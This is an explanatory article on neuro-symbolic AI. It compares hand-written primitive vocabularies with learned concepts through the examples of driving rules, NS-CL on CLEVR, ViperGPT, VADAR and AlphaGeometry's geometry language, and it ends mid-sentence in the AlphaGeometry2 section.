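# Hand-designed and learned primitives in neuro-symbolic AI

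## How neuro-symbolic systems connect perception to symbols, and why people choose the symbols

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with symbolic programs. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are tuned on examples during training until the outputs are right. Networks work well on raw data such as photographs and speech, but it is hard to tell from the weights what a network has learned. A symbolic program applies explicit rules to discrete symbols such as "red light" or "7". Anyone who knows the rules can follow its steps, but it cannot use a photograph until something has turned the pixels into symbols. In a neuro-symbolic system, the network produces the symbols and the program reasons with them.

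The program can only work with the symbols and operations it has. Its primitives are the ones its rules use without breaking them down further, and together they form its primitive vocabulary. People usually write this vocabulary by hand. Some systems form their own primitives, but critics often complain that nobody can explain these primitives and that they stop working outside the task they were learned on. To judge that complaint, it helps to know how the system's parts fit together and what hand-written vocabularies are good for.

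### From an image to an answer

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) explains the usual arrangement with a car that must decide whether to stop. The input x is a dashcam image, and the concepts are a green light, a red light and a pedestrian, each true or false. A neural network, the concept extractor, takes x and outputs p(c | x), the probability of each possible set of values c for the concepts. For one image, the extractor might give 0.9 for the red light, 0.2 for the pedestrian and 0.1 for the green light. The prior knowledge K is a rule, written by a person, that the car stops if there is a pedestrian or a red light and otherwise may go. An inference layer then works out the answer y, stop or go, from c and K.

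One common way to do this last step is to add up probabilities:

p(y | x; K) = (1/Z) · Σ_c 1[c and y satisfy K] · p(c | x)

The term in square brackets equals 1 when K allows that combination of concepts and answer, and 0 when K forbids it. Z scales the results so that they sum to 1, and in this example Z equals 1. The green light does not appear in K, which leaves four combinations of the other two concepts. A red light and a pedestrian together have probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, a red light alone 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, a pedestrian alone 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and neither 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. K allows "go" only in the last case, so "stop" gets 0.92 and "go" gets 0.08.

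The training data usually consist of images and correct final answers, because labelling every light and every pedestrian is expensive. Training adjusts the extractor's weights to make the correct y more probable, without directly correcting the concepts in between, and leaves K as its author wrote it.

"Red light" and "pedestrian" are predicates here, symbols that are true or false of something. A predicate can also relate several objects, as Holding(robot, cup) does. Many tasks need more than one rule over a few predicates, so people supply a domain-specific language (DSL) for them, a small programming language made up of primitives and rules for combining them. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, Chaudhuri's survey of systems that write programs in such languages, gives an example from laboratory video of mice. The DSL has primitives that pick distance and acceleration measurements out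 of the tracking data, plus general constructs such as "if, then, else". A system found a short program in this DSL for spotting a "sniff". If two mice are close together, the program labels the behavior a sniff; otherwise, it does so only if the difference between their accelerations is small. The program was right 87% of the time, against 89% for a neural network on the same task.

### Where the symbols get their meaning

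The rule about red lights would work just as well with "blob 2" in place of "red light", because nothing in it refers to an actual light. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) uses this observation to object to theories that treat the mind as a symbol-manipulating machine. Harnad defines a symbol system as a set of arbitrary tokens that explicit rules combine based only on their shape. A person can interpret the whole system as being about something, but the interpretation comes from the person. Harnad compares the machine to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more characters. The symbol grounding problem is to explain how symbols could have a meaning that doesn't depend on an outside interpreter.

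Harnad's own proposal was a hybrid in which neural networks would learn the features that distinguish horses, or stripes, from everything else, and the words "horse" and "stripes" would name whatever the networks pick out. These symbols could then be combined to define new ones, as in zebra = horse & stripes. Someone who had never seen a zebra could recognise one from that definition, because "zebra" inherits the grounding of its parts.

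The concept extractor has roughly the role Harnad gave the networks, but it usually learns from less informative feedback. Harnad had in mind a network trained with the name of each thing it was shown, such as "horse" for a horse, while the driving system is trained only on whether the car should have stopped.

### Why people write the vocabulary

The plainest reason to keep a hand-written list of primitives short is that it leaves fewer programs to search. With M primitives, there are M^K possible programs of K steps (K here is not the prior knowledge above). Ten primitives give 10^5 = 100,000 programs of length 5, and forty give 40^5, or about 102 million. *BabyTheorist* (Baek, Baek and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which a learner sees only pairs of images from before and after a change, uses the same count. Its richest setting has just 14 primitives, but each step must also pick the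 objects to act on, which makes 216 options per step and about 470 billion sequences of length 5.

A good search visits only a small part of such a space. Rules about which operations fit together exclude many sequences, and others are redundant, such as a move right followed by a move left. Trained networks can steer the search towards likely programs, and large language models can often write a whole program directly. Designers who rely on search still keep the vocabulary small. *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) solves grid puzzles by pairing a small language model with a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidate programs. Its DSL has 41 operations. The paper describes the ideal DSL as one that suits the model's abilities but is small enough for the algorithm to go through millions of programs.

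The same arithmetic explains why people want a machine to extend its own vocabulary. A six-step solution written with 10 primitives is one of a million possible programs. If an eleventh primitive does three of those steps at once, the solution shrinks to four steps and is one of 14,641. But if the new primitive doesn't help with a six-step task, the number of possible programs grows from 1 million to about 1.77 million. A new primitive therefore has to help with many tasks to be worth adding. Library learning looks for such primitives by building new functions out of earlier solutions.

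Ordinary rules also make the network hard to train. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. If the network's output feeds into a rule such as "stop if the red-light score is above 0.5", raising the score from 0.90 to 0.91 doesn't change the decision, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show how to adjust the weights. The probability formula avoids this because the chance of stopping rises smoothly with the probability of either concept. But the formula sums over every combination of concepts, and a system that reads five handwritten digits and reports their total has 100,000 combinations. Compiling the rules into a more compact form helps a great deal in practice, as Marconato and colleagues explain, though the sum remains intractable in the worst case.

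*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) counts the belief that the symbolic part must be differentiable among the field's misconceptions. In *EM-NeSy*, Seibt, De Raedt and Marra (2026) present one method that doesn't need a differentiable symbolic part. It first computes how probable each set of concept values is given the correct answer, then trains the network towards those probabilities, so gradients run only through the network. In the driving example, knowing that the answer was "stop" raises the probability of a red light from 0.9 to about 0.98 and that of a pedestrian from 0.2 to about 0.22. Other methods treat the program as a black box, but according to *CTSketch* (2025), they learn slowly and reach low accuracy when a task has many inputs.

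All of these methods train a network around an existing program. Learning the program's vocabulary of operations as well is harder, because swapping one operation for another is an abrupt change and gradient descent needs small steps. Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, make the change gradual by giving each position in a program a weighted blend of operations, which narrows towards a single operation during training. Their system learns its own set of operations this way, and it handles some new combinations and longer programs on which the purely neural methods they compared it with fail. The tests are small (sequences of 20 items in their own suite), but they show that gradient descent can learn a vocabulary, and the remaining obstacles are mostly computation and scale.

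The case for human design is stronger when it comes to meaning, because correct answers are weak evidence of what the intermediate symbols stand for. In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) studied a system that identifies plants from photographs of leaves. Its program is a decision tree, taken from a forestry database, that uses the leaf's margin, shape and texture. The researchers selected photographs for which this trained system named the right plant but the same symbols from a general-purpose model led to the wrong one. People who judged the trained system's symbols rejected its margin label in 58.8% of cases and its shape label in 60.0%. Because the selection favored difficult photographs and the judges agreed with one another only modestly, these figures can't be used to estimate how often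 the system's symbols are wrong in general. They do show that a system can reach a right answer through symbols that most people would call wrong. Marconato and colleagues call one version of this a reasoning shortcut.

A fixed program written by a person narrows what the symbols can mean, because they have to produce right answers through rules that somebody understands. If the system also writes the rules, it can swap the meanings of any two symbols, adjust the rules to match, and remain just as accurate. Naming the symbols by hand protects against this less than it seems to, because a name like "pedestrian" tells readers what to expect without constraining the network.

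Finally, people can check operations they have named. A biologist can read the mouse program and object that two animals may be close together without sniffing. Chaudhuri describes controllers in which a short symbolic test decides whether to use a symbolic action or hand over to a neural network. To prove such a controller safe, a verifier checks that it remains safe whatever the network outputs. The intermediate symbols also help locate the fault when an answer is wrong. Stein and colleagues trace one wrong answer to a green cylinder that the perception model had mislabelled as rubber.

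These checks depend on grounding, though. A proof that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true covers only the situations in which the perception system sets that symbol to true, and these may not match the situations in which a pedestrian is present.

### How large the vocabulary should be

A person who writes a vocabulary decides in advance what solutions can look like. *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) describes a well-adapted domain-specific language (DSL) as one that has short expressions for the common ideas of a domain and long ones, or none, for irrelevant ideas. Many systems return the shortest program that fits the examples, so when several programs fit, the language in effect determines which one is returned. *Modelling Program Spaces in Program Synthesis with Constraints* (2025) describes the resulting trade-off between making the space of programs expressive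 enough for real problems and keeping it small enough to search.

The driving example shows both sides of the trade-off. Marconato and colleagues consider an additional rule that lets a car in an emergency proceed if no pedestrian is on the road. Nobody can write that rule using only the concepts "green light", "red light" and "pedestrian", and more data will not help, because an emergency and an ordinary red light produce the same values of c. Adding an "emergency" concept fixes this and doubles the number of concept combinations from 8 to 16. Adding ten concepts to the original three as a precaution would raise the number to 8,192.

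According to Macfarlane and colleagues, the drawbacks of DSLs include the skilled work needed to get this balance right, the risk that the result may be useless elsewhere, and the computation that search requires. Chaudhuri adds that an unnecessarily restrictive language can hinder learning. Even so, people usually leave the symbolic part unchanged once it is written. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, observe that in most systems where a network guides a symbolic search, such as AlphaGo, only the network learns. They name AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that proposes new lemmas, as an exception. Stein and colleagues think large pre-trained models have largely solved perception, and that the remaining problem is to determine which symbols and which program a task needs.

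Some approaches combine hand-written primitives with learned ones. *Learning Neuro-Augmented Domain-Specific Languages* starts from a deliberately minimal DSL, finds programs in it, and replaces parts of those programs with trained networks. It then adds the networks to the language as new primitives. The language can then express more, but the new primitives have no written definitions.

### What a system can learn, and how to test it

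A learned abstraction is any primitive, predicate, function or concept that the system formed itself. It may consist only of numbers in a network. The new primitives just described are like this, and so are the operations in Macfarlane and colleagues' system, though less obviously. Those operations are discrete and the system can recombine them like words in a language, but what each one does depends on the weights of the network that executes it. A person has to run an operation on many inputs and guess what it does.

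An abstraction can also be code without a name. Chaudhuri shows a function that the library-learning system DreamCoder can extract from two text-editing programs. The function replaces every occurrence of one character in a string with another. A programmer can work that out from the code in a minute. A function that calls five other unnamed functions takes longer to understand, and at some point such code becomes too hard to read in practice, even if it is readable in principle.

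Or it can be a named definition that people can check, like Harnad's zebra. The name alone helps little, but a person can test the definition "horse & stripes" on some animals and see whether it picks out the right ones.

The form of an abstraction therefore gives a first indication of how well people can understand it, but no more than that. Three tests go further, and they apply equally to a colour word learned from pictures, a robot's predicate and a chess concept:

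- Can a person say what the abstraction means, and check that this is right?
- Does it keep that meaning on new tasks of the same kind, for example with more objects or longer programs? This is within-domain transfer.
- Does it work in a different kind of task or environment? This is cross-domain transfer.

In the first test, writing a plausible description is easy, but checking it is hard. The description has to predict what the abstraction will do on inputs that weren't used to write it. Checking also requires people who agree on the right answer. In the leaf study, the judges' agreement on texture was close to chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.05, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so nobody could say whether the system was correct when it called a leaf "smooth".

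Baek and colleagues test transfer within a domain by having a learner infer an operation from one pair of before-and-after images, then apply it to a different starting image. This is a useful precaution because a system could reproduce the original pair by memorising it. A good score on the new image still does not quite show that the operation has a stable meaning, since the system may get both images right for the wrong reasons.

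Results on transfer across domains need the most careful interpretation. An operation that recolours squares on a grid cannot be applied in a kitchen, whether it was learned or written by a person. A failure to transfer is therefore evidence against learned primitives only where hand-written ones would have done better.

If an abstraction passes all three tests, it is "understood" in the working sense that people can explain, predict and reuse it. The tests don't settle whether the symbol means anything to the system. Harnad proposed a similar behavioural test, which checks whether a system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to, but he conceded that passing it is "no guarantee" of subjective meaning. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) is harsher about a robot whose symbols work because its programmers defined success and chose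 the settings. It argues that the robot models part of what language does, but that "a model of lactation does not produce milk". *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) distinguishes whether a system's internal symbols can be meaningful in themselves, which was Harnad's concern, from whether the system understands anything. Harnad also thought that engineers could often ignore whether symbols have intrinsic meaning, because a purely symbolic machine may do its job without it. He suspected, though, that grounding the symbols would improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision.

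## Visual question answering: learned concepts inside a hand-written language

In visual question answering, a system has to answer a question about an image, such as "How many cubes are behind the sphere?" Many neuro-symbolic researchers have tested their systems on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated images from 2017 that show up to ten simple solids. The solids come in three shapes, eight colours, two materials and two sizes. The pictures are plain, but some of the questions take many steps to answer.

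In *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019) wrote the operations for visual question answering, such as "filter" and "count", by hand. Their system, NS-CL, learned the concepts these operations work with, such as "red" and "left", from images paired with questions and answers. The learned concepts have ordinary English names, and researchers later reused them in other tasks, so NS-CL is a good first test of the complaint that learned primitives can't be explained or transferred.

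### How NS-CL answers a question

NS-CL has three parts. A perception module finds the objects in the image and turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers. A parser, also a neural network, translates the question into a program. An executor then runs the program on the embeddings. The programs use a DSL with 13 operations. "Filter" keeps the objects that fit a concept, "relate" finds the objects in some relation to a given one, "query" looks up an attribute such as shape, and "count" returns the number of objects in a set. The others combine sets of objects, compare their sizes, or check whether two objects share an attribute.

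Six years later, Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu (2025), in *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts*, gave a formal definition of such a concept:

concept = ⟨parameters, program, neural nets⟩

orange = ⟨{x}, filter(x, ORANGE), {ORANGE}⟩

left-of = ⟨{x, y}, relate(x, y, LEFT-OF), {LEFT-OF}⟩

The parameters are the objects the concept applies to, one for "orange" and two for "left-of". The program is the operation that applies the concept to them. ORANGE in capitals is a vector the system learns. The definition also covers actions such as "put-left-of", which has a precondition (the robot is holding x), a result (x is left of y) and a learned controller that generates the movements. The result uses the same "left-of" concept as the questions about pictures.

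To test whether an object is orange, NS-CL passes the object's embedding through a small network for colour and compares the output with the ORANGE vector. Leaving out a term that assigns each concept to its attribute, the formula is:

p(o is orange) = σ((cos(colour(o), ORANGE) − γ) / τ)

The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, where γ sets the threshold and τ sets how sharp it is.

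Suppose a scene contains, from left to right, an orange cube, a blue sphere, a green cylinder and an orange sphere, and the question is "What shape is the orange object left of the cylinder?" (The scene and its numbers are hypothetical, and CLEVR has no orange objects.) The parser produces this program, which the executor runs from the inside out:

query(shape, filter(orange, relate(left, filter(cylinder, scene))))

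Each step before the last outputs a mask, with one number per object for the probability that the object is still selected.

| Step | Orange cube | Blue sphere | Green cylinder | Orange sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scene | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| filter(cylinder) | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| relate(left) | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| filter(orange) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

"Relate" needs a single reference object, so the executor rescales the second row to sum to 1, which puts 0.997 on the green cylinder. It then weights the learned "left-of" probabilities by these numbers to get the third row.

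For "orange", let γ be 0.2 and τ be 0.1. The cube's cosine similarity to ORANGE is 0.50, which gives σ(3), or about 0.95. The blue sphere's is −0.10, which gives about 0.05. The orange sphere scores 0.97 for colour, but it had only 0.03 after the previous step because it is on the wrong side of the cylinder. "Filter" takes the smaller of the old and new values, so the orange sphere stays at 0.03.

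"Query" rescales the scores again, giving the orange cube a weight of 0.994. If the cube's shape scores are 0.97 for "cube" and 0.02 each for "sphere" and "cylinder", the system answers "cube" with a probability of about 0.95. For "How many orange objects are left of the cylinder?", "count" would add up the last row and get 1.06, or roughly one.

Gradient descent can adjust the ORANGE vector because all these numbers change smoothly. It can't choose operations this way, so the parser learns by trial and error, with a reward whenever its program gives the right answer. A wrong program can also earn the reward, since "the red object left of the sphere" and "the red object left of the cube" may be the same object in one scene. But the wrong program will give a wrong answer in some other scene, so training over many scenes favours the right one.

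The order of the training examples also mattered. Training began with questions about individual objects in three-object scenes, then added relations, longer questions and more objects. When Mao and colleagues used crowded scenes from the start, the perception module did no better than random guessing.

### What people supplied and what "orange" means

The 2019 paper describes the learning as free of explicit supervision, meaning that nobody labelled the objects' colours or wrote a program for each question, although people still supplied a good deal of other information.

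| Part | Supplied by people | Learned from questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | All 13, including their arithmetic | Nothing |
| Concept names | A list of words and the type of each | Nothing |
| Concept meanings | Nothing | A vector per concept and a network per attribute |
| Finding objects | A detector trained on 4,000 images with boxes drawn around the objects | Nothing |
| Describing objects | A network trained on ordinary photographs | Adjustments to that network |
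| Translating questions | Rules that pick out the concept words, and the order of the lessons | The translation into programs |

"Orange" is therefore readable because someone put the word on a list and wrote a rule to find it in the question. Its content is a vector. Nobody can tell from the numbers that it represents a colour, but people can check it by looking at which objects it selects. NS-CL classified the colours, shapes, materials and sizes of objects correctly about 99% of the time. It was less accurate on spatial relations, which CLEVR's questions don't test directly. To teach them, Mao and colleagues had to add questions such as "What's the number of objects that are left of the cube?"

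The learned concepts probably matched their names because those names also appear in the answers. When a scene has one cube and the answer to "What colour is the cube?" is "red", the training example almost labels the object. A system that swapped red and blue would get such questions wrong. The driving example lacked this protection because its only answers were "stop" and "go".

Writing the operations by hand also helped. In earlier neural module networks, operations such as "find" and "compare" were small networks trained together. According to *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023), this produced modules that were not faithful to their intended tasks. In NS-CL, "count" always adds up the mask, so training can't change what it does.

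The learned concepts could still be wrong. One test used training images in which cubes were always grey, blue, brown or yellow and cylinders were always red, green, purple or cyan. A system that learned its concepts directly from these images told shapes apart by colour, and failed when the test images reversed the pattern. Mao and colleagues solved this by training the attribute networks beforehand and freezing them, and NS-CL then scored 98.9% on the reversed images. On real photographs, NS-CL once answered a question about a cake correctly after selecting a dish instead of the cake, a mistake visible only in the execution trace.

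### Larger scenes and new colours

In 2019, NS-CL stood out for how little training data it needed. After training on 5,000 images, less than 10% of CLEVR's training set, it answered 98.9% of the test questions correctly. The best of the other systems tested reached 68.4% with a tenth of the data, though several matched NS-CL when trained on the full set. Mao and colleagues attribute the difference to NS-CL's hand-written operations, because the other systems also had to learn how to count and compare.

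The concepts also kept their meaning in larger scenes. In one experiment, NS-CL trained on short programs and scenes with fewer than six objects, then scored 98.8% on scenes and questions of any size. Two competing systems scored 90.9% and 91.9%. The test was easier than it sounds, because the parser had already trained on the full dataset, including long questions, and the researchers had removed questions that required counting more than six objects. The result is good evidence that concepts such as "red" transfer to scenes with more objects, which is the within-domain transfer described earlier, but it doesn't show that the system could work out longer questions by itself.

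NS-CL's vocabulary could also grow. The system was first trained on scenes without purple objects, then given 100 images that contained them, and afterwards it answered 93.9% of questions about such scenes correctly. The parser had again been trained on the full dataset, so only the visual concept was new. Mao and colleagues' 2025 article describes a later system, FALCON, that learns a concept from one or a few examples. It also uses sentences that relate the new concept to familiar ones, such as "X is a kind of Y", and picks a vector that fits both the examples and the sentences. Much as in Harnad's zebra example, a description in familiar terms supplies part of the new word's meaning.

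### What had to be rebuilt for other tasks

To test whether the concepts would work in a different task, the NS-CL team matched images with captions such as "There is a box right of a cylinder." The original DSL couldn't handle all of these captions because its "relate" operation needs a single reference object, so the program fails when the scene has two cylinders. The team wrote a new DSL for captions and trained a new parser, but left the visual concepts unchanged. The system judged 97.0% of the image–caption pairs correctly, compared with 68.9% for a standard neural network trained on the task.

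The learned concepts carried over but the hand-written DSL had to be replaced, which is the opposite of what critics usually predict. The transfer was modest, though, because the images came from the same visual world. Other systems also managed it. On the captions that the old DSL could express, NS-CL scored 96.9%, while two competing systems with new parsers scored 95.5% and 97.0%.

Adapting the system to scenes from the video game Minecraft required more changes. The researchers added two operations, one that finds the "most" of something (for example the closest animal) and one that checks whether an object belongs to a set, and trained the system on 10,000 new scenes. It reached 93.3%, so the method worked in both visual settings, but the concepts did not transfer from one to the other.

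Robot manipulation is a bigger step because the robot has to act on what it recognises. The 2025 article by Mao and colleagues describes a system by Kalithasan and colleagues (2023) that used visual concepts from NS-CL-style training on images to guide a robot. The system had to learn new policies for moving objects through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Another robot system in the article recognises objects with a large pre-trained vision-language model instead of NS-CL's concepts.

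According to the 2025 article, the approach enables "zero-shot transfer" of concepts across tasks and even domains, meaning that a concept works in a new setting without further training. In its example, an agent learns "apples" from pictures and then follows the instruction "push the apples". The article also lists reliance on a predefined DSL as a limitation of many such systems, and adds that systems for images, 3D scenes, human motion, video and robots "have been built in isolation, with limited shared knowledge among them".

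These statements are consistent if the zero-shot claim is about single concepts. A vector for "apple" can help a robot find the apple without retraining, but someone still has to provide a way to pick it up and a language for requesting it, so the whole system is not zero-shot. The article describes a shared library, in which "close to" means related things in a photograph, a video and a kitchen, as a goal for future work.

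### Letting a language model write the program

Mao and colleagues describe several ways to relax the fixed vocabulary. A system can use grammar to turn each new word into a concept, so that an unknown adjective becomes a property of objects. It can also build new concepts from old ones, as DreamCoder does with functions, or a large language model can choose the concepts while it translates the question into a program.

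ViperGPT needs no training for the task. Surís and colleagues gave the language model Codex a list of functions and had it write a Python program for each question. The functions included "find", which locates whatever a phrase describes, "verify_property", which checks an attribute, and "compute_depth", which estimates how far away something is. The list contained only a description of each function and examples of its use, and existing vision models carried out the functions. For a picture of children and muffins with the question "How many muffins can each kid have for it to be fair?", the program found eight muffins and two children, divided eight by two and returned 4.

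Any short phrase can now serve as a concept, so nobody has to list "muffin" in advance or train a vector for it. In 2023 this flexibility came with lower accuracy. ViperGPT correctly answered 48.1% of the questions in GQA, a test with real photographs, while the best system in the comparison that had trained on GQA reached 72.1%.

Surís and colleagues write that their approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction", because Python executes the program exactly as written. This guarantee covers the steps in the code, but not whether "find" has found a muffin or whether the code answers the question. Marsili, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Agentic AI for Spatial Reasoning with a Dynamic API*, found that ViperGPT's programs often left out a large part of a complex question. A hand-written primitive with a clear name can also be wrong. Marsili and colleagues point out that in VisProg,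 a similar system whose operations people wrote by hand, the operation for "behind" crops the part of the image above an object.

Marsili and colleagues built VADAR, in which language models write new functions so that the system is not limited to a fixed list. It starts with five supplied tools that locate objects, measure them in the image, estimate depth, answer simple visual questions and check whether two bounding boxes show the same object. A language model reads 15 questions at a time, without the answers, and proposes functions that might help with such questions, such as "is_behind" or "find_closest_object_3D". A second model writes the code, and the system runs it on placeholder inputs to catch errors. A third model then uses the functions to write a program for each question.

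The new functions have names and readable code, so they are much easier to inspect than the ORANGE vector. But the automatic test only catches code that crashes, so a version of "is_behind" that checked whether one object was above another would pass.

On a CLEVR test of 1,155 questions, VADAR scored 53.6%, VisProg 31.2%, and ViperGPT 26.2%. GPT-4o scored 58.4% answering without a program. The comparison with ViperGPT is not entirely fair, because VADAR used GPT-4o to write its programs and ViperGPT used the older GPT-3.5, although Marsili and colleagues report that ViperGPT worked better with GPT-3.5. When they replaced the vision tools with perfect ones, VADAR rose to 83.0% and ViperGPT to 42.6%, so most of VADAR's errors came from the vision tools rather than its programs.

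The new functions seem to have helped only a little. On a sample of 100 questions, a version that wrote programs without them scored 60.7%, a version with them scored 64.0%, and the best version, which also had better prompts, scored 66.7%. In *Transductive Visual Programming*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that 94.2% of VADAR's programs still relied on the basic tools. They attribute this to VADAR creating functions before it has solved anything, without evidence of which ones will be useful.

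Their own system first solves questions with the basic tools, then groups similar solutions and has a language model turn the common steps into a function. It rewrites the old programs to use this function, and rejects the function if any of them fails to run. Of the resulting programs, 36.3% used only the new functions. Accuracy on a set of difficult questions about real scenes was 33.3%, against 31.7% without the new functions and 29.9% for VADAR. The functions also helped, unchanged, on three other sets of spatial questions, which is a form of transfer, though all the tests involve measuring and comparing objects in pictures. The larger gain was in simplicity, since one call could replace several steps.

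More recent systems still use a hand-written set of basic operations. In *pySpatial* (2026), a model writes programs that call human-specified functions to explore a reconstructed 3D scene. In *SpatialClaw*, a model writes Python one step at a time and looks at each result before continuing, but it also starts with a supplied set of perception and geometry primitives. *DeSpatial* (2026) describes this kind of tool use as a general approach to spatial questions, in which a model can call operations for perception and geometric calculation as it gathers evidence.

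### Whether to train concepts at all

Training a network to learn the word "orange" from CLEVR may be a waste of effort if a general model can already recognise it. Stein and colleagues, whose leaf study appeared earlier, make this argument about foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data from the internet. They propose prompting such a model for the symbols and passing these to an ordinary program. A companion paper, *Neuro-Symbolic Programming in the Age of Foundation Models* (Stein, Naik and colleagues, 2025), argues more bluntly that prompting can replace task-specific neuro-symbolic training.

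On CLEVR, prompted models improved with scale. A model from the Qwen family scored 25% in its smallest version, 65% in a middle one and 90% in the largest, while a system trained with the neuro-symbolic framework Scallop scored 75%. Training can do better than this, since NS-CL had reached 98.9% on CLEVR in 2019, although with a different set-up. Prompting also scored higher than training on a test about family relationships in short stories. Training scored higher by 11 percentage points on sums of handwritten digits, 25 on handwritten formulas and 31 on leaves.

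Stein and colleagues attribute part of those losses to shortcuts that training rewards. When they added slight noise to the images, accuracy on handwritten formulas fell by 21 points for the trained system and 6 for the prompted one. On the CLEVR questions that Scallop answered correctly and the prompted system got wrong, Scallop had the right symbols only 14% of the time. In one example, it mistook a large blue sphere for a small one but still answered correctly because the program didn't use that sphere. As with the leaf photographs, the cases were selected, so the 14% is weak evidence of how accurate Scallop's symbols are in general. It does suggest that much of Scallop's advantage on CLEVR came from luck or memorised quirks of the data.

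The argument is strong for colours and household objects, and has become stronger as general models have improved. It is weaker for concepts that rarely appear on the internet. Stein and colleagues accept that specialised fields may need fine-tuning, and that small trained models still make sense where computing power is scarce.

Prompting doesn't remove the hand-written vocabulary either. In these experiments, people wrote the programs, and the prompt for the leaf test listed the permitted symbols, including six kinds of leaf margin. Prompting does change where the meanings come from. A foundation model's "orange" reflects how a great many people use the word, so it should work in far more settings than a vector trained on CLEVR. But it is also harder to isolate. An engineer can test the ORANGE vector in NS-CL and replace it without changing "cube", while a foundation model has no separate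 part for "orange" to replace.

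## Olympiad geometry and grid puzzles: what a hand-written vocabulary covers

NS-CL's 13 operations could express CLEVR's questions but not all of the captions its designers tried next, so they had to write a new language. Such gaps are easier to measure when somebody else sets the problems. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for secondary-school students, had 45 geometry problems between 2000 and 2024. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of grid puzzles, each with a different rule. Experts wrote vocabularies for both. The first geometry language could not state a third of the IMO problems. A person could often write a solution to an ARC puzzle in the language written for it, but the computer had trouble finding one.

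### A formal language for geometry

AlphaGeometry is a system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2024 to prove theorems in plane geometry. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, describe both the original and its successor. The original language has nine predicates. They cover equal lengths, perpendicular lines, parallel lines, points on a common line, points on a common circle, equal angles, equal ratios of lengths, an angle with a given value and a ratio with a given value. A person first translates the problem into these terms. Suppose the task is to show that a triangle ABC in which AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. The translation names the triangle, states that the two sides have the same length, and ends with the goal:

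```
eqangle b a b c c b c a
```

This line states that the angle between BA and BC equals the angle between CB and CA.

A symbolic program called the deduction engine then works out what follows from the starting facts. It applies a fixed set of rules, adds each new fact to its list, and repeats until the rules yield nothing new. One part of the engine does algebra on angles and lengths. It handles ratios by taking logarithms, which turns AB/CD = EF/GH into log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH, a linear equation that is easy to solve.

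Many proofs need a point that isn't in the original figure. The textbook proof about the triangle above adds M, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABM and ACM then have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent and their angles at B and C are equal. The deduction rules don't determine which of the endless possible points to add, so AlphaGeometry uses a neural language model to propose a construction. The engine then runs again with the extra point, and this repeats until the engine reaches the goal or the search ends without a proof.

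The model learned from 100 million synthetic examples. To make one, a program draws a random diagram, lets the engine deduce everything it can, picks one of the resulting facts and traces back the premises and steps that led to it. Some proofs use points that aren't needed to state the theorem, and the model learns from these which points are worth adding. Of 30 IMO problems that the language could express, the engine solved 14 alone and 25 with the model.

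The model writes its proposals in the same language. A typical one amounts to "construct a point A on line EF such that AB = CD". Training can therefore make the network better at choosing constructions, but it can't add a new kind of relation. In return, a person can follow every proof, because the engine makes each deduction with named rules.

Readable rules can still contain mistakes. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), which presents the competing solver HAGeo, mentions erroneous proofs that may come from bugs in AlphaGeometry's code, so an IMO gold medallist checked HAGeo's proofs by hand.

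### What AlphaGeometry2 could state and solve

The 45 IMO problems become 50 in AlphaGeometry's language because the translation splits some of them in two. The nine original predicates can express 33 of the 50, or 66%. Chervonyi and colleagues extended the language by hand to cover more of them.

| Addition in AlphaGeometry2 | Example of what it can express |
|---|---|
| Two predicates for questions that ask for a value | Find the angle between AB and CD |
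| Three predicates for linear equations of lengths, log-lengths or angles | AB + CD = EF |
| A notation for moving objects, with 11 cases | As X moves, the circle through A, B and C always passes through a fixed point |
| Three predicates for checks on the diagram | AB is shorter than CD |
| Predicates for points that coincide and for the centre of a circle | A and B are the same point |
| Points that must meet three or more conditions | I is the incentre of ABC, and IA = 2·IB |

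These additions raised coverage to 44 of the 50 problems, or 88%. The other six involve three-dimensional figures, inequalities, non-linear equations or an unspecified number of points. The new predicates can express sums of lengths and, through logarithms, products of lengths, but not sums of products, so an equation such as AB² + CD² = EF² cannot be translated directly.

The number of problems solved rose from 27 to 42. The wider language accounts for only part of this increase. The team also rewrote the engine to run over 300 times faster, trained a stronger language model on about 300 million theorems, and ran several searches at once that shared the facts they had proved. But the first version's language couldn't express 11 of the 44 problems that AlphaGeometry2's language could, and AlphaGeometry2 failed on only two of the 44. At least nine of its 15 extra solutions must therefore be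 for those 11 problems.

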